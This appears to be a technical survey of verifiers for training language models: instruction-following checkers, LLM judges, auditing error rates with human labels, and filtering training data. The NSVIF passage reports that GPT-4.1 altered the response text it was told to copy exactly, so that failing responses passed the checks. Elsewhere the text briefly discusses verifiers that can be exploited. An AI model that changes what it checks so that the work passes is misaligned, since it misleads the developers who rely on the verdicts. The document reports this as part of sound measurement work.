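A second audit found this bug and three others. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed samples of responses that had narrowly failed, and people then checked every verdict it disputed. The code that splits text into sentences treated tables, lists and structured data as prose. As a result, 33% to 59% of the failures in the samples for constraints on sentence order were false.

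Another bug affected logic puzzles that models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format that uses curly brackets. The code took everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one, so it failed when a response contained more than one JSON object, causing 1,051 false failures. Fixing it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on these puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed three of the four bugs and rescored the responses. The remaining bug, in the code that reads numbered lists, accounted for about 27% of the sampled failures on one type of constraint.

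These audits examined only failed responses, so they could find only false negatives. Vasileva also reviewed the responses that passed and found specification errors. For a constraint requiring a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing responses contained empty blocks.

Contradictory instructions can also reveal false positives. If a prompt bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone", and a response passes both checks, at least one checker is wrong. Vasileva gave the 15 models 444 impossible prompts, and no response passed every check. That rules out some false positives, but a single failed check is enough to reject a response, so the other checks could still have been too lenient.

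### Code for hard constraints and a model for soft ones

VerIF, Peng and colleagues' method of combining code with an LLM judge, developed from a comparison on a benchmark for judges. That benchmark is also called IFBench, but Peng and others created it separately. Each item contains an instruction and two responses, and the verifier has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. In the table, "hard" means that the worse response breaks only hard constraints, and "soft" means that it breaks only soft ones.

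| Verifier | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the low scores suggest the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Code often can't distinguish two responses that differ only in tone, for example. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, did better than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't. But QwQ-32B did poorly on length and keyword constraints, which are the easiest to check with code.

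To build training data, the researchers had a model describe constraints that each existing response already met, then added those constraints to the original instruction. This avoids most unrealistic combinations, because at least one response is meant to meet all the constraints. They generated the length constraints with a script, since models often misjudge length. The final set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints are soft.

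During training, QwQ-32B reads all the soft constraints at once and gives a single verdict. Training with VerIF's combined reward raised the strict IFEval score of an early *Tülu 3* model from 68.4% to 84.5%. Using only code raised it to 74.7%, and using only QwQ-32B for every constraint raised it to 81.7%. The QwQ-32B score is much closer to the combined score than the judge benchmark results would suggest.

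Even on eight GPUs, QwQ-32B took about three minutes to score a batch of 512 responses, or 80% of each training step. The researchers therefore trained a smaller verifier with 7 billion parameters. They collected about 130,000 complex instructions, had six models respond to them, and trained the small verifier to imitate QwQ-32B's verdicts. It needed one GPU and about two minutes per batch. The policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 77.1% when the same 7-billion-parameter model served as the verifier without this extra training.

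### How well judges check single constraints

Researchers can test code with examples close to a constraint's limit. Soft constraints have no such limit, so researchers compare a judge's verdicts with labels from people. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this for 653 constraints in 141 instructions. A small model wrote the responses, and people labelled whether each response met each of its constraints, using "yes", "partial" or "no". Three people labelled a shared tenth of the instructions and mostly agreed. The judges were then tested on whether they gave the same labels as people.

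People labelled 555 of the constraints "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Accuracy is therefore not very informative here. The researchers also report macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on each of the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table includes the judge that always answers "yes" for comparison.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
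|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 85.5% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 |

Only a few judges beat 85.0%, all by less than a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1 but was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was much weaker on the rare labels. "Partial" was the hardest label for the judges, who most often mistook it for "yes". If a developer wants every constraint fully met, many of these errors would be false positives in a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The benchmark has only 33 "partial" labels and 65 "no" labels, so small differences in macro-F1 don't mean much.

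Judges' labels also varied between runs on the same material. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times, with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its label at least once on 2.9% of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. Reasoning improved macro-F1 in all four models tested with and without it, but it didn't always make the labels more stable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the share of unstable labels from 2.9% to 14.1%.

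Judges looked much more accurate in the *SEQUOR* test. Canaverde and colleagues took 500 pairs of a constraint and a task, and asked two strong models to write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Four judges then checked one constraint at a time. They were right on 98.1% to 98.8% of the answers that broke the constraint, and on 84.9% to 91.1% of those that followed it.

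So the judges in *SEQUOR* rarely missed a violation, while those in *MCJudgeBench* often did. The violations in *SEQUOR* were probably easier to spot, because models had written them on purpose. The constraints were easier too, since the filters had removed those on which judges disagreed, and the four tested judges were the three used for filtering and a close variant of one of them. The judges also saw only one constraint at a time, and judges tend to catch fewer violations when they check many constraints at once. The lower figures for good answers in *SEQUOR* may partly reflect bad labels. The researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, so some answers labeled as good may have violated the constraint, in which case the judges were right to reject them.

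### Turning an instruction into logic

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate the whole process, from splitting the instruction to the final verdict. The name refers to the combination of neural networks, here language models, with symbolic logic. Their system, NSVIF, works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them.
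2. It decides whether code or a judge should check each constraint.
3. It writes a Python function or a short judge prompt for each one, then runs them all.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict.

If a function crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it before a judge takes over. Besides a list of requirements, the formula can express conditions, such as "If you mention a price, give it in euros", and choices, such as "Use a table or a list". The system also reports which constraint failed and why, which a model can use to correct its response.

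To test it, the researchers built VIFBench, a set of 820 writing tasks with two to ten constraints each. The response follows the instruction in 391 of them and doesn't in the other 429. The table shows rates calculated from the paper's error counts, all with GPT-4.1 as the language model.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole instruction | 99.5% | 80.9% | 0.19 |
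| One judge with an optimised prompt | 55.8% | 9.6% | 0.46 |
| Several judges that debate | 84.7% | 27.3% | 0.57 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 87.5% | 18.9% | 0.69 |
| NSVIF | 95.4% | 5.4% | 0.90 |

The plain judge accepted almost every response, including 347 of the 429 bad ones. NSVIF accepted only 23 of those bad responses. Most of the improvement came from splitting the instruction into constraints and combining the verdicts with logic, even when a judge checked every constraint. Using code for checks added the rest. The main F1 measure, which combines precision and TPR, was 69.1% for the plain judge and 94.8% for NSVIF.

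GPT-4.1 was supposed to copy each response exactly into the checking code, but in all 23 false positives it changed the text so that it passed. A program that sends the original text directly to the code would avoid this. Of the 18 false negatives, 12 came from wrong verdicts on soft constraints and four from functions that the model couldn't repair.

NSVIF needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 was only 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge. The small model found every constraint in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 it assigned at least one to the wrong kind of check. For instance, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

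VIFBench also suits this approach because code can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The other two, topic and tone, need a judge, and the researchers chose them because people rarely disagree about them. The advantage would probably be smaller on instructions with mostly soft constraints.

### Combining the verdicts

Once each constraint has a verdict, the developer has to combine the verdicts into one score. Averaging gives credit for every constraint the response meets. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if the response meets them all and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the verdicts, as Li and colleagues do to select good responses, gives the same result as the all-or-nothing score when every verdict is 0 or 1. The product and the all-or-nothing score differ when the checks return fractions, as some of the checks by Purpura and colleagues do. For example, six scores of 0.9 have an average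 of 0.9, a product of 0.53 and a strict all-or-nothing score of 0.

VerIF combines these methods by averaging two all-or-nothing verdicts. The table compares the methods on an instruction with three hard and three soft constraints.

| Constraints the response breaks | Average of all six | All-or-nothing | VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hard | 0.83 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
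| One hard and one soft | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

An average distinguishes all four responses, but it gives a fairly high score to one that breaks what may be the user's most important constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues weight each constraint's verdict before adding them up, so a developer can make some constraints count more. VerIF gives a response that breaks three hard constraints a higher score than one that breaks one hard and one soft constraint.

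The choice also affects how errors add up. If a verifier checks six constraints, each check is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all six verdicts are right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). With an all-or-nothing score, a response that meets every constraint would be wrongly rejected about 26% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require each check to be right more than 99% of the time.

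False positives, however, become rarer. If a response breaks one of the six constraints, the verifier accepts the response only when it misses that violation and gets the other five checks right, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁵). The average of the six verdicts is less sensitive to a single mistake, since one wrong verdict changes it by only 0.17.

Real errors are often not independent. If the code reads the wrong part of a response, every check can fail at once. In Vasileva's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the code scored the whole output, including any reasoning. The model met 42.1% of individual constraints, ranking 11th of 15 models, but it met every constraint in 39.4% of its responses, ranking third. Vasileva attributes the small gap between the two scores to the missing tags, which made constraints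 fail together, rather than to any special skill at following many constraints at once.

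## Measuring a verifier's errors before using it

A verifier's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a developer's own data. The xVerify models, for example, did far worse on VerifierBench than on their own test set. Developers can instead measure a verifier's errors on the kind of responses it will judge, which takes a few hundred human labels.

### Auditing accepted and rejected responses

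The audit has four steps:

1. Generate responses with the model and prompts that the verifier is meant for, run the verifier on all of them, and record the share it accepts.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted responses and another from the rejected ones.
3. Have people label each sampled response as right or wrong without seeing the verdict.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of its group, then calculate TPR and FPR.

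Suppose a verifier accepts 2,600 of 10,000 responses to math problems. People label 300 of the accepted responses and find that 208 are right. They also label 300 of the rejected responses and find that 8 are right.

| | Responses | Right in the sample | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 2,600 | 208 of 300 | 1,803 | 797 |
| **Rejected** | 7,400 | 8 of 300 | 197 | 7,203 |
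| **Total** | 10,000 | | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The verifier accepts 1,803 of about 2,000 right responses, so its TPR is about 0.90. It accepts 797 of about 8,000 wrong ones, so its FPR is about 0.10, and J is 0.80.

Skipping the fourth step would give a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.24, since the verifier accepted 208 of the 216 right responses in the samples and 92 of the 384 wrong ones. Both rates are too high because accepted responses make up half the labels but only about a quarter of the pool. A developer who labels only accepted responses will never find a false negative. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Patients who test positive in a screening are more likely to get the definitive test, which makes the screening seem to miss fewer cases than it does, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

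With the right scaling, the method works even for a bad verifier. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling for online comments and notes that a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decision.

The TPR in the example depends heavily on eight responses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.95, while the interval for the FPR is 0.09 to 0.12. In the medical study's simulations, standard corrections were unreliable when there were few false negatives. Labelling four times as many rejected responses would roughly halve the uncertainty in the TPR.

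Labelling mistakes matter most in the rejected sample, where right responses are rare. If people marked 3% of the 292 wrong responses there as right, the false-negative count would rise from 8 to about 17, and the estimated TPR would fall to 0.81. Labels also depend on the labelling rules. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined all 2,821 programs in one group that had passed a weak set of tests but failed a stronger one. As Zhang refined the rules, the share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.8% to 47.6%, partly because some of the stronger tests rejected correct code.

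### Bounding rare false positives

An audit that finds no false positives doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a verifier rejects all n wrong responses in a random sample, its FPR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a verifier with an FPR of 3/n would reject all n only about 5% of the time. If the verifier accepts one of the n responses, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| To show that the FPR is below | Wrong responses needed if none pass | If one passes |
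|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

Sampling from the accepted responses often takes fewer labels, because all the false positives are among them. Say the verifier accepts 26% of the 10,000 responses, as before, but all 300 accepted responses in the sample are right. Then at most about 1% of accepted responses are wrong, or 26 in the whole pool. The pool contains about 7,200 wrong responses, so the FPR is below about 0.4%. Reaching the same bound with a random sample of wrong responses would take more than 800 of them.

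These figures apply when the developer chooses the sample size in advance. If the developer checks an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stops once it looks good, the result is less reliable than it seems. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks them.

Even a large random sample can only reveal errors on responses that the model already produces. A developer can look for others by writing test responses of known quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this for a task in which a model gives a decision and cites reasons for it. The test responses included faithful explanations, padded ones, and ones that cited only irrelevant material. Before any training took place, the tests showed that a verifier checking only the decision couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful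 ones, because both gave the right decision.

### The same verifier on easier and harder questions

Suppose the developer uses the verifier from the example on two new pools of 1,000 responses each. In the first pool, 20% of the responses are right, as in the audit. The second pool comes from harder questions, and 2% of its responses are right. TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.10 in both pools.

| | 20% right | 2% right |
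|---|---|---|
| Right responses accepted | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| All responses accepted | 260 | 116 |
| Precision | 69% | 16% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If p is the share of responses that are right, then:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When right responses are rare, even a verifier with a low false positive rate (FPR) accepts more wrong responses than right ones. To reach 69% precision on the harder questions, the verifier would need an FPR of about 0.8%.

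Precision is the relevant measure for filtering training data. This verifier would produce a training set that is mostly right for the easier questions but mostly wrong for the harder ones. Overall precision can hide this difference if the data mixes both.

For rewards, J is more useful, because learning with GRPO depends on how much more often right responses earn a reward than wrong ones, and that difference is the same in both pools. But a developer can't find exploitable errors from J, so they also have to look for them, for instance with test responses like those above.

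For selection, the relevant measure is precision among the responses that the system returns. If the system picks at random from the accepted responses to a question, this is the precision among that question's accepted responses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if the system returns the highest-scoring response, the relevant measure is precision among the top scorers. That can be higher or lower than precision among all accepted responses, so the audit should label the top-scoring responses.

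TPR and FPR can also correct a score that a verifier gives to a model. The verifier accepts 11.6% of responses to the harder questions, which greatly overstates the 2% that are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

share right = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this example, the formula gives (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 2%. When few responses are right, the result is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. An FPR of 0.11, which is within the audit's margin of error, would give 0.8%. A low J increases this sensitivity because the formula divides by J. The correction also assumes that the TPR and FPR from the audit still apply to the new responses.

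### How errors change with the model and the question

A verifier's error rates often change with the model whose solutions it judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong solutions it accepted, therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if it had accepted every right solution from Qwen3-32B, its J (true positive rate minus FPR) on that model's work would have been only 0.17.

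The researchers used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger models weren't failing on a harder set of problems. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic mistakes, which judges can spot easily, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early on and then reason consistently from it.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether judges recognised right solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of right responses to the hardest quarter of problems (false negatives), compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right solution when their own answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives on hard problems. In the earlier example, the two pools had the same TPR and FPR, but a judge without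 reference answers would probably have a lower TPR on the harder pool.

Checkers that use reference answers can also get worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues, in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), found that rule-based checkers accepted only 92% of right answers from models that reason at length, less than they accepted from weaker models. For code, Iyengar found that false-positive rates were higher for more capable models on three benchmarks. When the verifier gives a score, Iyengar attributes the increase to the acceptance threshold, so resetting the threshold for each model may help.

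All these studies compare different models. A single policy could drift in the same way during training, but Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis for checkers that use reference answers, because researchers have hardly measured it during reinforcement learning. The safest approach is to repeat the audit on the policy's own responses during training.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) explains how repeated audits can also mislead. Suppose a verifier checks only a word limit, and the developer audits it by how well its verdicts predict whether the whole response is good. Once the policy has learned to keep to the limit, nearly every response passes, and those that are still bad are bad for other reasons. The verdicts then barely predict overall quality, and the developer may replace a verifier that still works. Labelling whether each response meets the word limit, separately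 from its overall quality, and keeping some old responses that break the limit would avoid this.

### Errors that responses or judges share

The sample sizes above assume that errors are independent, but a checker that rejects one answer written as an interval will probably reject the next one too. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 prompts with eight responses each from a small Qwen model. The correlation between errors on responses to the same prompt was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the verifier gets all eight right or all eight wrong. For k verdicts with correlation ρ, the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information is:

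effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Eight responses with a correlation of 0.53 therefore count as only 1.7 independent responses. If a developer labels eight responses to each of 75 prompts, the 600 labels carry about as much information as 128 independent ones. Labelling one response to each of 600 prompts avoids this problem.

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and other symbolic expressions. Some of it may arise because the verifier makes more errors on hard prompts than on easy ones, which would cluster errors by prompt even if they were independent within each one. Xin didn't separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same prompt, and calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts without human labels, so 0.53 is only a rough guide.

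Using several LLM judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by most of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

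Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar, and combining their votes in more sophisticated ways barely helped. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the error rates may not carry over to math, but judges do seem to share mistakes there as well. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges.

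Using a panel of models instead of people to audit a verifier is therefore risky. The panel is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the verifier, especially if the verifier is also a language model, and the audit will miss those mistakes. Human labels may also be unreliable. In Xin's study, two people labelled the same 200 responses and agreed on every one. Xin considers this agreement suspiciously high for answers that can be ambiguous, and recommends that future studies have people label the responses separately and set rules in advance for resolving disagreements.

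### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. The table adapts the protocol's parts about verifiers and adds the sampling details needed to interpret an audit.

| Item | What to report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version and extraction settings; for a judge, also its output limit and whether it scores whole responses or single criteria | A named library version and its settings |
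| Responses | The model, its stage of training, the prompts and the number of responses per prompt | 10,000 prompts with one response each, before training |
| Labels | Who labelled the responses, how many from each group, and how often the labellers agreed | 300 accepted and 300 rejected |
| Acceptance rate | Share accepted, with crashes and missing verdicts counted separately | 26%, no crashes |
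| Error rates | TPR and FPR with confidence intervals | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.95) and 0.10 (0.09 to 0.12) |
| Youden index | J with a confidence interval | 0.80 (about 0.72 to 0.85) |
| Breakdown | Error rates by difficulty and type of answer | Separate rates for numbers, fractions and intervals |
| Deliberate tests | Responses written to fool the verifier, and how many passed | Empty answers and answers that list several values |

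Breaking down a verifier's accuracy by type of answer matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. In Xin's human-labelled sample, a checker that compares numbers was right on 99.2% of small numbers but only 75.0% of answers that ended in a full stop.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers who use a verifier in training report its error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They also ask researchers to name the program that grades the final model separately from the one that supplied the rewards, and to release the individual verdicts so that others can check them.

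## Filtering questions and responses for training data

Once developers know a verifier's error rates, they can use it to build a training set. They first check the questions and reference answers, then generate responses and keep the ones that pass.

### Checking the questions and reference answers

The Indian education company PhysicsWallah had 1.78 million exam questions in physics, chemistry, math and general reasoning, some with wrong answer keys. To prepare them for reinforcement learning, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (*Aryabhata 2*, 2026) first removed questions that needed an image, contained broken LaTeX, lacked necessary information or belonged to another subject, which left 1.36 million.

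They then tested the keys by having GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write one solution to each question. A Qwen model judged whether the final answer matched the key. If it didn't, GPT-OSS-120B tried four more times, and then another 16 if none of those matched. A single match was enough to keep the question. About 80% of the questions passed at the first attempt, 8% in the second stage and 4% in the third. The researchers dropped the rest and kept 1.25 million.

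The extra attempts let the filter keep more hard questions with correct keys. A model that solves a question 30% of the time will probably fail at the first attempt but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 21. However, the model also has 21 chances to match a wrong key. If the key to a multiple-choice question is B, the right answer is C, and the model picks B 5% of the time, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

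Most of these wrong keys get through in the later stages. The table applies *Aryabhata 2*'s acceptance rates to 100,000 questions, assuming that 3,000 have wrong keys and that the model matches each wrong key 5% of the time.

| Stage | Questions accepted | Wrong keys among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 80,000 | 150 | 0.2% |
| Four more attempts | 8,000 | 529 | 7% |
| Sixteen more attempts | 4,000 | 1,300 | 32% |

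The judge's mistakes can also let wrong answer keys through. If it wrongly reports a match 2% of the time, about 35% of wrong keys would pass even if the model never gave the answers they list.

A stricter rule is to keep a question only if the key is the model's most common answer. A wrong key that the model matches 5% of the time would almost never pass. But this rule also removes questions with correct keys if the model usually gets them wrong. Neither rule catches a wrong key if the model tends to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

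*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) filters questions written by a model. Qwen3-4B reasons step by step, then writes a question and its answer together. It then solves the question several times without seeing that answer, and a filter called answer-consistency keeps the question only if the most common result matches the original answer. An older filter, self-consistency, ignores the original answer and keeps a question if at least half of the solutions reach the same answer.

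For each filter, a small model was trained with GRPO on the questions the filter kept, and the model's average accuracy was measured on three math benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Filter | Questions kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| Reward-model score | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |

The model scored 54.2% when trained on only about 900 of the filtered questions, more than when trained on all 5,000 unfiltered ones. But correct answer keys may not explain the whole gain, because the reward-model filter came within a point of the best result without comparing answers. It scores several responses to each question and drops questions whose worst response scores poorly. Both filters may help partly by removing questions that are confusing or too hard.

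### Removing questions that are always or never solved

A question gives GRPO no training signal if every response to it earns the same reward, even if its answer key is correct. Developers therefore estimate each question's *solve rate*, the probability that a response from the model is correct. Rastogi and colleagues sampled four responses per question from GPT-OSS-20B, the model they were about to train, and sorted the questions by how many responses were correct.

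| Correct responses | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Trivial | About 5,000 questions, to teach the answer format |
| 1 to 3 of 4 | Learnable | About 80,000 questions, in the main phase |
| 0 of 4 | Challenging | About 15,000 questions, in the last phase |

In the last phase, the model wrote 64 to 128 responses to each question. If a question has a solve rate of 2%, the chance of getting at least one correct response is 15% with eight responses and 92% with 128, so with 128 GRPO usually has a correct response to learn from.

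Four samples give only a rough estimate. A question with a solve rate of 20% has a 41% chance of being labelled challenging, and one with a solve rate of 80% has the same chance of being labelled trivial. Some developers filter during training instead. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops a question whenever all its responses are right or all are wrong. Li and colleagues, in their primer on reasoning data, point out that a solve rate applies only to one model, one verifier and one way of sampling. They recommend publishing each estimate with these details and its date.

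Wrong keys also make questions look hard. In the earlier example, a question with a wrong key has an 81% chance of getting no match in four attempts, so most of the questions with wrong keys that pass the first check would end up in the challenging group. Questions can also look hard because the verifier rejects correct answers written in a different form. Checking a sample of the never-solved questions by hand before training would show how many are hard and how many are faulty, so that the model isn't trained on rewards based on wrong keys.

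Fine-tuning doesn't depend on differences in reward, so there is less reason to filter by difficulty, and the evidence is mixed. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) got better results by selecting questions by difficulty, as rated by a language model, or by response length than with standard text-quality filters. But *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions about images, found that filtering by difficulty and removing very short examples each made the trained model worse. It attributes the decline to less varied answers, and its final dataset keeps all 583,000 examples.

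### Generating responses until one passes

Once the questions are ready, the developer can generate responses and apply rejection sampling. For example, in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 1.89 million prompts and gave each one to three strong models: AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Each model kept generating responses to a prompt until one scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a verifier that depended on the type of task.

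| Task | Verifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Math-Verify, then a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model if necessary | 0 or 1 |
| Code | Up to 10 test cases | Share of tests passed |
| Science | The same Qwen model, comparing the answer with the reference | 0 to 1 |
| Instructions | IFEval's code, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for other constraints | Share of constraints met |
| Conversation | A reward model | 0 to 1 |

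The same threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. A program can fail one of 10 tests and still pass, but a response to an instruction with five constraints has to meet them all. The researchers then removed responses that were unusually hard for a language model to predict, as well as long phrases that recurred across the data.

They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of the three sets of responses. The prompts and verifiers were the same, but the results differed widely.

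| Source of the responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79.4% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

All three sets had passed the same checks, so something else must account for most of the difference. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a response is correct. In *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar verifiers for an earlier dataset but warn that nobody has rigorously verified its responses.

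For tasks with many steps, developers have to decide how much of a response to keep. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds training data for agents, here models that carry out computer tasks through a command line. One agent writes tests for each task, another attempts it, and the researchers keep the attempt only if it passes every test. In some sessions, a simulated user asks for changes over several rounds. The researchers cut failed rounds from the end of these sessions but keep failures that the agent later repaired, since these show how to recover from a mistake. About 70% of the sessions they kept contain such a repair.

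### How filtering changes the data

As the previous section showed, accepted responses are more often wrong on harder questions. Generating responses until one passes gives those questions as many training examples as the easy ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 2% of wrong ones. The table shows how long it takes for a response to pass and how likely that response is to be wrong.

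| Solve rate | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 10% | 9 | 17% |
| 1% | 35 | 69% |

If the questions were split evenly among the four solve rates, 22% of the training examples would be wrong. The developer could instead sample the same number of responses for every question and keep all that pass. This would reduce the share of wrong examples to 3.5%, but 58% of all examples would come from the easiest questions and 2% from the hardest. As a compromise, the developer could stop after eight attempts per question. About 10% of the examples would then be wrong, and most of the hardest questions would be left without any examples.

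False negatives instead reduce the share of right answers written in forms that the verifier often rejects. Suppose 10% of a model's right answers are intervals, such as (0, 3], and the verifier accepts only half of these but 95% of the other right answers. Its overall TPR is still about 0.90, but intervals make up only 5.5% of the right answers in the training set. If a model learns these proportions and generates the next training set, which the same verifier filters, the share drops to 3.0%, and after another round to 1.6%. Generating responses to each question until one passes doesn't prevent this, because the response that passes has its answer in a form that the verifier accepts.

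Strict verifiers can also remove hard questions. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, using programming data in which a model wrote both the solutions and the tests. They kept only solutions that passed every test, and varied the number of tests from one to four. With more tests, the share of hard problems in the training set fell. Moving from one test to two improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring more than two made it worse.

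Many of the rejected solutions may have been good. Of 100 programs that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Tests written by senior programmers mostly agreed with the junior programmers' tests, but agreed with the model's tests little more often than chance. The most common fault in the model's tests was that they were correct but incomplete, which lets bad programs through.

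### Cross-checked code for instructions

Instructions have no answer key, so the developer has to test the code that checks the responses. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) introduced AutoIF, a method for doing this. A language model writes new instructions that code can check, along with several Python functions and test cases for each one. Any of these could be wrong, so AutoIF runs every function on every test case. It drops functions that crash or get most of the cases wrong, and cases that most of the functions get wrong. It keeps an instruction only if at least one function and one case remain.

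To catch misreadings that the functions and cases share, the model translates each function back into an instruction, and a small model trained to spot contradictions compares this with the original instruction. This step removed about 15% of the material. It probably catches large errors better than small ones, since "at most 100 words" doesn't directly contradict "under 100 words".

AutoIF then adds each instruction to 16 requests from real chats, generates eight responses to each combination and keeps those that pass the code's checks. A language model rates how well each remaining response fits the request, and AutoIF drops any that score below 8 out of 10.

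### Preference pairs from accepted and rejected responses

Rejection sampling throws away the rejected responses, but some training methods use them too. A *preference pair* consists of an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt. The most common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases this quantity:

log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))

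Here y⁺ is the accepted response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. Training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike the usual form of reinforcement learning, DPO can use a fixed set of responses generated in advance.

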